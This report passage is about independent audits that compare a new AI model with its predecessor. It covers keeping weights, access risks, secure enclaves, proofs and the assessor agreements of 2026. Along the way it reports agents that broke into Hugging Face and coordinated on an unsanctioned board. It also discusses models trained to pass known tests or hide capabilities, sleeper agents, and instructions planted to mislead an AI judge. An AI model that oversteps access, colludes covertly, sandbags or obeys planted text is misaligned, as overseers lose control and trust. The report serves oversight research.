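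A checkpoint such as R needs to be kept only while a model whose safety case relies on it is in use, and for some years afterwards in case someone finds a fault late. New York's original rule of keeping documents for the length of deployment plus five years would work for weights too. If N replaces R after a year and stays in service for another year, the developer would keep R for seven years, which would cost about $2,100. But if N then becomes the reference for a newer model, that model's safety case also relies on R, so the five years start only when the newer model goes out of use.

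## Comparing the models without giving them away

Keeping R and proving that it is genuine helps only if an auditor can compare it with N. To allow this, the developer has to give outsiders some access to two of its most valuable files, so it will want to know exactly what it could lose.

### What could leak

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven security risks that arise when outsiders evaluate a closed model. They wrote the report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. The taskforce drew on 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

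The risks include theft of the model, accidental exposure and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model. Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance by adding a backdoor. Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's login, and access persistence is access that stays open after the evaluation ends. The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks.

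Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high if the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access, medium if the access substantially helps an attacker, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for the types of access that matter most to R and N. A dash means "not applicable".

| Risk | Sending prompts | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data |
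|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

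Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The access types are also too broad for our purposes. "Reading internals" covers both weights and activations, but the high rating for theft refers to copying the weights. An auditor who can see activations at one layer but can't copy the weights is much less of a threat.

"Changing internals" has the worst ratings overall, and it includes steering, which auditors need in order to check what a feature does. But the main danger of manipulation is a lasting change that affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. An auditor who steers a temporary copy of N can't cause that if the developer deletes the copy when the audit ends. The developer has a better argument for withholding its training data, which stage-wise diffing requires, because the data would help a competitor reconstruct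 N's abilities.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

The Apollo researcher who wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints says that some secrets are valuable only in bulk, such as training data or a large collection of a model's chains of thought, which a competitor could use to train a copy. Other secrets, such as a model's architecture or a trick in its training algorithm, take only a few sentences to describe.

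A limit on outgoing data makes it impractical to copy a whole model. Suppose the auditor works on the developer's machines and can take out at most 100 megabytes a day. Copying N's 2 terabytes would then take about 55 years. The useful results are far smaller. The average differences from the Activation Difference Lens are 80 kilobytes, and Diff Mining's counts for 200,000 tokens are less than a megabyte. A crosscoder for R and N with 131,072 features would be about 8.6 gigabytes, but the auditor can leave it on the developer's machines and take out only the findings.

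No such limit can protect N's hidden width. Suppose the auditor can take out only yes-or-no answers, and guesses that the width is a multiple of 64 no greater than 16,384. There are 256 possibilities, so eight well-chosen questions are enough to find the right one. The auditor could also see the number on a screen and remember it. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement, which lets the developer sue if the auditor discloses the width, though the auditor will still know it.

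The results of a diff-based audit can reveal sensitive information in very little data. For narrowly fine-tuned models, 80 kilobytes of activation differences were enough to show what the training had been about. A data limit that protects N's weights for 55 years could therefore still let out part of N's training recipe on the first day.

### How much the second model adds

Giving the auditor access to R as well as N means a thief could steal a second model, but the added loss may be small. After a year on the market, R has probably lost much of its commercial value, and competitors have had time to train on its answers. The added risk is greater if R is still one of the developer's best models or if the auditor needs a version without safeguards.

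The bigger concern is still what the pair reveals about the training done between the two models. If N had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and R didn't, a competitor would learn something about the developer's latest post-training.

Using an older reference does not reliably hide the developer's recipe, since it did little to hide the subject of narrow fine-tuning. The developer could instead delay the audit until the recipe is out of date, but then people would use N before anyone outside had checked it.

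### The auditor has secrets too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure audits protect only the developer. They define the wider problem with sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and Q the information that it needs from the other side. With D for the developer and A for the auditor, there is a mutual privacy problem if:

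$$P_D \cap Q_A \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_A \cap Q_D \neq \varnothing$$

In our example, the auditor needs activations from R and N, which the developer wants to keep private. The auditor wants to keep the tests private, but the developer wants to be sure that the auditor stays within the agreed limits, and the easiest way for the developer to be sure is to watch every test.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls worked when no test was under way. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it controls the model and usually knows when an evaluation is taking place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the tests could train a model to behave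 safely only on those tests, or to hide what it can do.

The dated commitments to R and N remove part of this danger, because the developer can't retrain a committed N to pass the tests. The developer can still train N's successor on those tests, so the auditor would need new ones for the next comparison. Some tests also have to stay secret because they contain dangerous information, such as questions about weapons. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens mostly use ordinary texts, so an auditor who runs only those methods has much less to keep secret.

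Secrecy can also make an audit less effective. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it could have helped the organisation now called METR find more worrying behaviour in an early audit if it had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give auditors more access and information, and that independence may be worth having to rediscover a few things. That seems right for R and N, because the developer can explain both models' file formats and known quirks without seeing the tests.

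### Handing over the weights

The simplest arrangement is to give the auditor both checkpoints. The auditor can then hash the files, run any comparison and change plans without the developer ever seeing the tests. But the auditor needs about 50 Nvidia H100 processors to hold both models at once, and security good enough to protect 4 terabytes of trade secrets.

Meta tried something like this in February 2023, when it distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues use this leak as their example of accidental exposure. A contract can require the auditor to delete the files afterwards, but the developer cannot check that every copy is gone.

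*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports that most evaluators struggle to get copies of frontier weights. Those who succeed tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which a developer handed over a frontier model's weights just to keep an outsider's tests secret.

### Working on the developer's premises

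The auditor's staff can instead work at the developer's offices and on its machines, so that R and N stay there. The staff leave with what they remember and any notes and files the developer allows them to take.

This arrangement suits exploratory work. An auditor who finds a strange feature with a crosscoder can read the texts that activate it, steer N with it, and form a new hypothesis within a few hours. The auditor also works near developer staff who know the models.

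The auditor can ask for the hash of each file to verify the weights, but the developer's own software calculates and displays it, so a dishonest developer could show the right hash while loading the wrong weights. To rule this out, the auditor would have to bring a trusted machine or thoroughly inspect the developer's. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging and reviewing each session, among other protections, but this would give the developer a record of everything the auditor tried, including the tests.

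### A remote interface

With a remote interface, R and N stay on the developer's servers, and the auditor connects from outside. The interface can send back activations or run code that the developer has approved.

Sending out activations in bulk defeats the purpose. The activations needed to train a crosscoder come to 1.64 terabytes for one layer of N, nearly as much as N's weights, so a limit that protects the weights also blocks the activations. Activations can even reveal weights. Suppose W is a matrix of weights with 8,192 rows and columns, and the interface shows what goes into it and what comes out for 8,192 tokens. The auditor can put the inputs into a matrix X and the outputs into a matrix Y. If no token's inputs are a combination of the others', then:

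$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

This recovers W, apart from rounding errors. The auditor would have to take out twice as much data as W contains, so a data limit still protects the model as a whole. The developer can also prevent the calculation by showing activations at only one point in the model, which is all the Activation Difference Lens needs.

Running approved code solves the problem of size because the crosscoder can train next to the models. But the developer reads the code before approving it, so it learns how the auditor works. Waiting for approval also slows the auditor down. If each approval takes a day, an audit of 20 business days allows at most 20 rounds, whereas a researcher following up a strange feature could otherwise go through several in a morning.

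The auditor also can't see which files the server has loaded, so a late snapshot from N's training could take R's place unnoticed.

### Sending the tests to the developer

Developers reveal least if they run the auditor's tests themselves and send back the results. The Apollo researcher thinks developers should try this straight away with intermediate checkpoints. They would have to run an outsider's code on their own systems, but they could isolate it and have AI agents scan it first.

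The auditor gives up a lot in return. The developer sees all the tests, and the auditor has to wait for another round to ask follow-up questions. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the tests on R and N and returned all the results.

A developer could mislead the auditor without inventing any answers, by choosing which runs to report. Suppose R's true refusal rate on dangerous requests is 98% and N's is 95%. The developer runs 1,000 prompts through each model 20 times, then reports R's worst run and N's best. On average, R would refuse about 97.2% of the requests in its worst run and N about 96.3% in its best, so the reported gap would be about one percentage point instead of three.

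### An enclave that neither side can look into

An enclave can hide both the models from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype and ran safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried a similar system, made by the non-profit OpenMined, using the small model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, everything in that trial was public, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

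Google DeepMind took that step in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced the pilot on August 27. One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google, AVERI and OpenMined, describe the procedure:

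1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides check a signed hash of the software inside.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads its prompts and its own code. Each side can use a mock version of the other's material to prepare.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, and a tool checks that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
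5. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the results to whoever they have agreed on.

Blacking out the code works because the secret is how the developer combines operations. Individual operations, such as matrix multiplication, are not trade secrets, so the evaluator can know which ones are allowed without knowing their order. For R and N, the developer would upload both models, and the enclave would also have to hash each file and check the hash against the published commitment.

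The pilot fell short of this design in some ways. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody could inspect or approve all the hidden code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The protection also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. An auditor who doubts a developer's honesty should ask to use a cloud that the developer doesn't run.

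The evaluators also worked only with prompts and answers from one model on one H100. Running R and N at the same time would take about 50 H100s. The auditor could halve that number by running R first, storing its activations inside the enclave, and then running N. Either way, the enclave has to span several machines, which Trask and colleagues list as a next step. They say the main bottleneck so far has been legal agreements and code review rather than computing power.

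### What the enclave costs

Running a model in an enclave slows ordinary use only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% for a model with 32 billion weights and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The software that manages the enclave can add a little to the slowdown from the hardware protection. In *OpenPcc* (2026), it added a single-digit percentage for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it in the pilot.

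An enclave slows a model more when auditors record its activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 processors and copied out its activations with a tool called vllm-lens. The enclave slowed the model by 33% to 38% during recording, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use.

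The difference comes from how the main processor controls the graphics processor. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations, which the server normally records once and replays with a single instruction. Vllm-lens can't copy activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send the operations one by one, and in an enclave those messages have to be encrypted. NVIDIA likewise says that this encryption slows small units of work the most.

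In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds with neither the enclave nor the tool, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone and 2.168 seconds with both. So most of the delay comes from recording the activations, which would also slow the model down outside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the replay for layers that the auditor isn't studying. They work for Tinfoil, which sells this kind of hosting, but the figures don't make its product look good. Even a fivefold slowdown is acceptable for an audit that runs for a few weeks.

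Exploration inside an enclave takes more preparation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that ordinary debugging features don't work there, since they would let somebody watch or alter the program. The auditor's tools therefore have to be part of the approved software from the start. Pour Demain's design includes tools for recording activations, steering and calculating gradients, so an auditor could pursue many questions without submitting new code each time. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for such tools, with a controlled way to export the results. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also finds that existing secure audit infrastructure falls short of what is possible.

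| Arrangement | Who holds R and N, and who sees the tests | What leaves | How the auditor knows the right computation ran | Room to explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over the weights | The auditor holds copies; only the auditor sees the tests | Both models | Hashes the files and runs everything | Complete |
| The developer's premises | The developer holds the models and can watch the tests | Approved files, notes and memories | Inspects the machines or brings a trusted one | Very good |
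| Remote interface | The developer holds the models and sees texts and code | Activations or approved results | Mostly takes the developer's word | Good with direct queries, slow if code needs approval |
| The developer runs the tests | The developer holds the models and sees all the tests | Results only | Takes the developer's word | One round at a time |
| Enclave | The enclave holds both models and the tests; neither side sees the other's | Results that both sides have agreed to release | Checks the attestation and the hashes of both models | Good if the instruments are built in |

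### Proof without disclosure

It can seem as if an auditor can verify more only if the developer reveals more. Cryptography shows that this isn't always true. Suppose the developer claims that N's next-token probabilities are close to R's on a set of n text positions x:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x D_{KL}\big(P_N(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_R(\cdot \mid x)\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

A zero-knowledge proof could establish this for the two committed models without revealing their weights. The developer would have to reveal only that the average is no larger than ε, not its exact value. Running 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through both models comes to about 2 million tokens. At the speed FlashProve reached with Llama 4 Maverick, the proof would take one H100 a little over five hours. N would probably take longer, and the software would have to prove probabilities instead of checking replies.

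A crosscoder would take much more work to prove. At the same speed, one H100 would take about three weeks to prove the activations for 100 million tokens from each model, and the developer would still have to prove that it trained the crosscoder correctly.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't hide the tests from the developer, who has to run the models on the texts to produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues note that the audit schemes they reviewed let the developer see the whole audit. Other techniques let two parties compute a result together while both keep their inputs secret, but the parties have to specify every step of the computation formally. An enclave avoids most of this effort but requires both sides to trust the hardware.

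### Findings that someone has to read

Proofs work for claims that an auditor can write down as a calculation. A proof could establish that a crosscoder found 4,500 features that only N has, but not that all of them are safe, because somebody has to decide what each feature means and whether it matters.

People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and by steering the model with it. If those texts come from the public web, showing them to the auditor gives away little. If they come from N's post-training data, each one reveals a little about how N was trained. A competitor could learn something about how the developer trains its models even from a feature's description, such as "Responds when a grader is likely to penalise a long answer".

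Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. A LessWrong post, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, proposes giving this job to an open language model inside an enclave. Both sides can check which model is running. Because the model can follow instructions in ordinary language, nobody has to turn "look for signs of deception" into a formula. The model could read all 4,500 features and release only its verdict.

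The sleeper-agent study shows how such a verdict could be wrong. Claude flagged a larger share of features in the harmless control model than in the real sleeper agent, but steering experiments distinguished the two. So the model in the enclave would have to run experiments as well as read texts. The developer might also try to mislead it, for example by planting instructions in the texts it reads.

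A person therefore needs to see at least some of the secret material. The Apollo researcher reaches a similar conclusion about training data. A developer could run the auditor's grading prompts over the data and return only the scores, but the auditor would almost certainly need to see some raw examples to improve the prompts. The developer could share only the highest-scoring examples, or those on which different grading models disagree most.

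For R and N, the model in the enclave could rank the 4,500 features by how worrying they look and show the auditor the top ten. The auditor should also see a random sample of the rest, in case the ranking is wrong. If 5% of the remaining features were worrying, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only one were dangerous, the same sample would have about a 1% chance of including it, so the auditor would have to rely on the ranking.

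## The terms outside assessors get today

An auditor who wanted to compare R and N today would have to negotiate for access, because frontier developers grant it through a separate contract with each assessor. In 2026, outside assessors have mostly worked through a remote interface or at the developer's offices, apart from trials such as Google DeepMind's enclave. Some of the contract terms are now public.

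### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access.

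The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Both sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question on whether the hacking test itself had contributed. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, although comparing checkpoints could help answer that question.

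The investigators couldn't have made such a comparison anyway, because they had no access to the main model involved. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just taken part in a break-in. The encryption suggests that the weights still exist, so somebody could compare the model with its predecessor later if OpenAI keeps the weights and agrees to decrypt them.

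Instead of the model, the investigators had its transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They tested this set by picking 100 random messages from a message board the agents had used and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 is large enough for that kind of claim. If only 97% of the messages had a matching transcript, the chance of finding all 100 would be:

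$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

But the messages also came from OpenAI, so this test couldn't reveal messages missing from the board's records. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages the agents had exchanged through the same software. The investigators' understanding was consistent with that estimate, but they hadn't checked it carefully.

They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts, some of which came from agents running Sol. The investigators warn that their AI helpers were often unreliable. An auditor of N would have a further reason not to let N or a closely related model judge the differences, since it might share the fault.

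OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the published version to include 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. According to a statement on the first page, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but admit that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

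These terms fell well short of what METR had asked for in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove part of the training data and see how the behaviour changes, which would produce a second model to compare with the first.

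A separate pilot at OpenAI, from July 21 to August 11, had stricter publication terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators weren't allowed to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

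### Comparisons through an interface

Most outside evaluations require much less access. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, METR (2026) tested it through an API with access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI provided what it called the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Evaluators can't hash a model's weights through an API, so METR couldn't use the API to verify that it was testing the final checkpoint.

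Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, again including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access helps assessors judge N, but a comparison also needs R, which by definition is no longer the newest model.

Apollo Research's evaluations come closest to a diff-based audit. Its *Scheming research* summarises its tests for deception and sabotage. Apollo compared GPT-5.5 with earlier checkpoints and two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the baseline models.

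A conclusion like this depends on the baselines. In December 2025, Apollo judged that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. In its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo says only that the risk isn't substantially higher than for the baselines. If the baseline models were already riskier than people thought, the finding could be correct and still not reassuring. Agents running Sol used the unsanctioned message board in the same week that OpenAI published Apollo's assessment. That doesn't contradict Apollo's finding, because the older models might have done the same.

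The tested checkpoint also isn't always the released one. Apollo tested what it calls "near-final" versions of GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex, and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are research groups that study or test AI models, and Goodfire specialises in the models' internals.

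OpenAI says in general terms that assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms for each organisation are narrower, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of them on his blog, thezvi. A dash in the table means that the published accounts cited in this section don't give the term.

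| Assessor | Models and checkpoints | Access to internals | Duration | Staff access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | – | Four months, with a team of six | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can sample the models' answers; nothing deeper mentioned | – | – | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
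| Transluce | Selected public and unreleased models | – | Six weeks; a follow-on of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | Researchers who can provide context | Nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs | Yes, using its own interpretability tools | – | – | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Intermediate checkpoints are most useful for assessing the claim about training, and Apollo will also see relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. The agreement therefore puts part of the Apollo researcher's proposal into practice.

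It also allows far more work than the Hugging Face investigation, which had three people for six days, or 18 person-days. Six people for four months would provide about 500 person-days if they all work full time. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, notes that OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

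METR's assessment looks for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed in October. According to Mother Jones, that proposal described a way to work out the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. METR wrote that independent experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

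Goodfire is the only one of the four whose reported terms clearly include access to the models' internals. Its main job is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still do the work well, but an auditor checking a developer's claims shouldn't be working mainly for that developer's researchers.

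### Who decides what gets published

While these agreements were being negotiated, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

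Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve full reports, only redacting confidential information, as is its standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether there were major redactions. Allowing that disclosure is an improvement on the summer pilot.

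Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced this in September, they were still working out what Faculty could access and how it would report its findings, so there are no published terms on checkpoints, internals, duration or staff to compare with OpenAI's. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could also have a right to approve its reports.

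Anthropic has other outside reviewers. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of the automated research and misalignment sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as well as a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in the spring. Reviewing a risk report can reveal weak arguments, but it isn't a substitute for running the two models.

Developers have a legitimate reason to want these terms, because evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, which makes redaction a particular problem for diff-based audits. If N had learned to anticipate its graders during a certain kind of training on coding tasks, an auditor could hardly explain the finding without revealing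 something about that training.

Apollo's terms deal with this better than a simple right of approval would. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under these terms, an auditor could report that N had acquired a worrying feature and that OpenAI had removed the description of the training behind it, so readers would at least know what was missing.

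The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI gives a formal attestation, which here means a written confirmation, not a hardware signature. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit. In a comparison of R and N, however, the public might not hear about a fault until N has been replaced, so the auditor should be able to record the date and the checkpoint with the finding.

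### How much employee-like access would help

Critics say the November agreements don't give assessors the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed.

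Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Two other safety researchers whom OpenAI fired also see the agreements as a retreat. On thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but says none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

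OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally.

Access to Slack could show an auditor of R and N which checkpoints exist, though it sounds less important than access to activations. The list OpenAI prepares for the auditor might omit checkpoints from an abandoned part of N's training, even though the engineers would have discussed them at length. An auditor who could read those messages or talk freely to the engineers would know to ask for them.

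Giving an auditor all the access an employee has wouldn't be enough either. An employee normally trusts the label on a file marked R and has no reason to compare the file's hash with a commitment made before N existed. The auditor would need to make that comparison, no matter how many people they could talk to.

### What the agreements mean for R and N

None of the reported terms explicitly gives an assessor access to the internals of both a released model and its predecessor. Goodfire comes closest, because monitoring a training run normally means looking at the same model at several points. But its terms don't specify which checkpoints it will get, and most of its work is for OpenAI's own researchers. METR can sample answers from several checkpoints of a run, which is enough to see whether a behaviour has become more common. Apollo will have the tools and computing power for independent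 tests, but its published terms don't mention activations.

The reported terms also do not tie any checkpoint to a dated hash. OpenAI selects the models and checkpoints for Apollo and Transluce, so an assessor could receive a late snapshot from N's training labeled as R. Because the assessors will be working on site, OpenAI could easily let them check the files against published hashes and, for past models, against saved answers.

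The link to the deployed model is also missing, partly by design. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, to find problems early. If OpenAI then trains a model further before releasing it, the findings won't automatically apply to the released version. The summer pilot had a similar problem because OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, and METR and Redwood assessed it as it stood by July 21. OpenAI later said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

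Little in the current terms would help anyone repeat the work later. Transluce expects to return in 2027 for additional models and deeper access to OpenAI's evaluations, not to rerun the first assessment. No published term requires OpenAI to keep the checkpoints that the assessors examine, although storing them would cost very little.

### Where current practice stands on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, auditors have deeper access and rely less on the company's claims. AAL-4 would be continuous verification that could withstand attempts by the company to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

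METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API fits AAL-1. The Hugging Face investigation probably does too, because OpenAI supplied all the data and the investigators had only six days, although they worked on site and tested how complete the data was. Apollo's assessment could approach AAL-2 because it lasts longer and includes training data and records of interventions. How close it gets will depend on how often OpenAI uses its right to withhold information. None of the three comes near AAL-3 or AAL-4.

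Each level applies to a whole audit, but an individual claim within it can have better support than the rest. If OpenAI published hashes of R and N and ran them in an attested enclave, an auditor could be nearly certain of having examined those two files but might still rely entirely on OpenAI for their training history.

### What the law can compel

EU law provides the strongest legal right of access, but gives it to the European Commission rather than to independent auditors. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer is complying if the information it has requested isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

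That wording seems broad enough to cover activations and perhaps weights. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these fines apply from August 2026.

The article refers to access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the Commission might have to justify a request for R separately from one for N. The Commission would have a good argument if the developer's safety case for N relied on R. But a right of access would not help if the developer had deleted R, and the Act requires developers to keep documents, not weights.

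The Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a role but no right to demand access. Its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models can remove even that role in the case where a diff-based audit would be most useful.

In the United States, most of the pressure is political. The White House Accord that leading AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation, but Reuters reports that the one-page text doesn't say how reviews should work. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of fulfilling the accord, a claim that would be hard to disprove because the text has so little detail.

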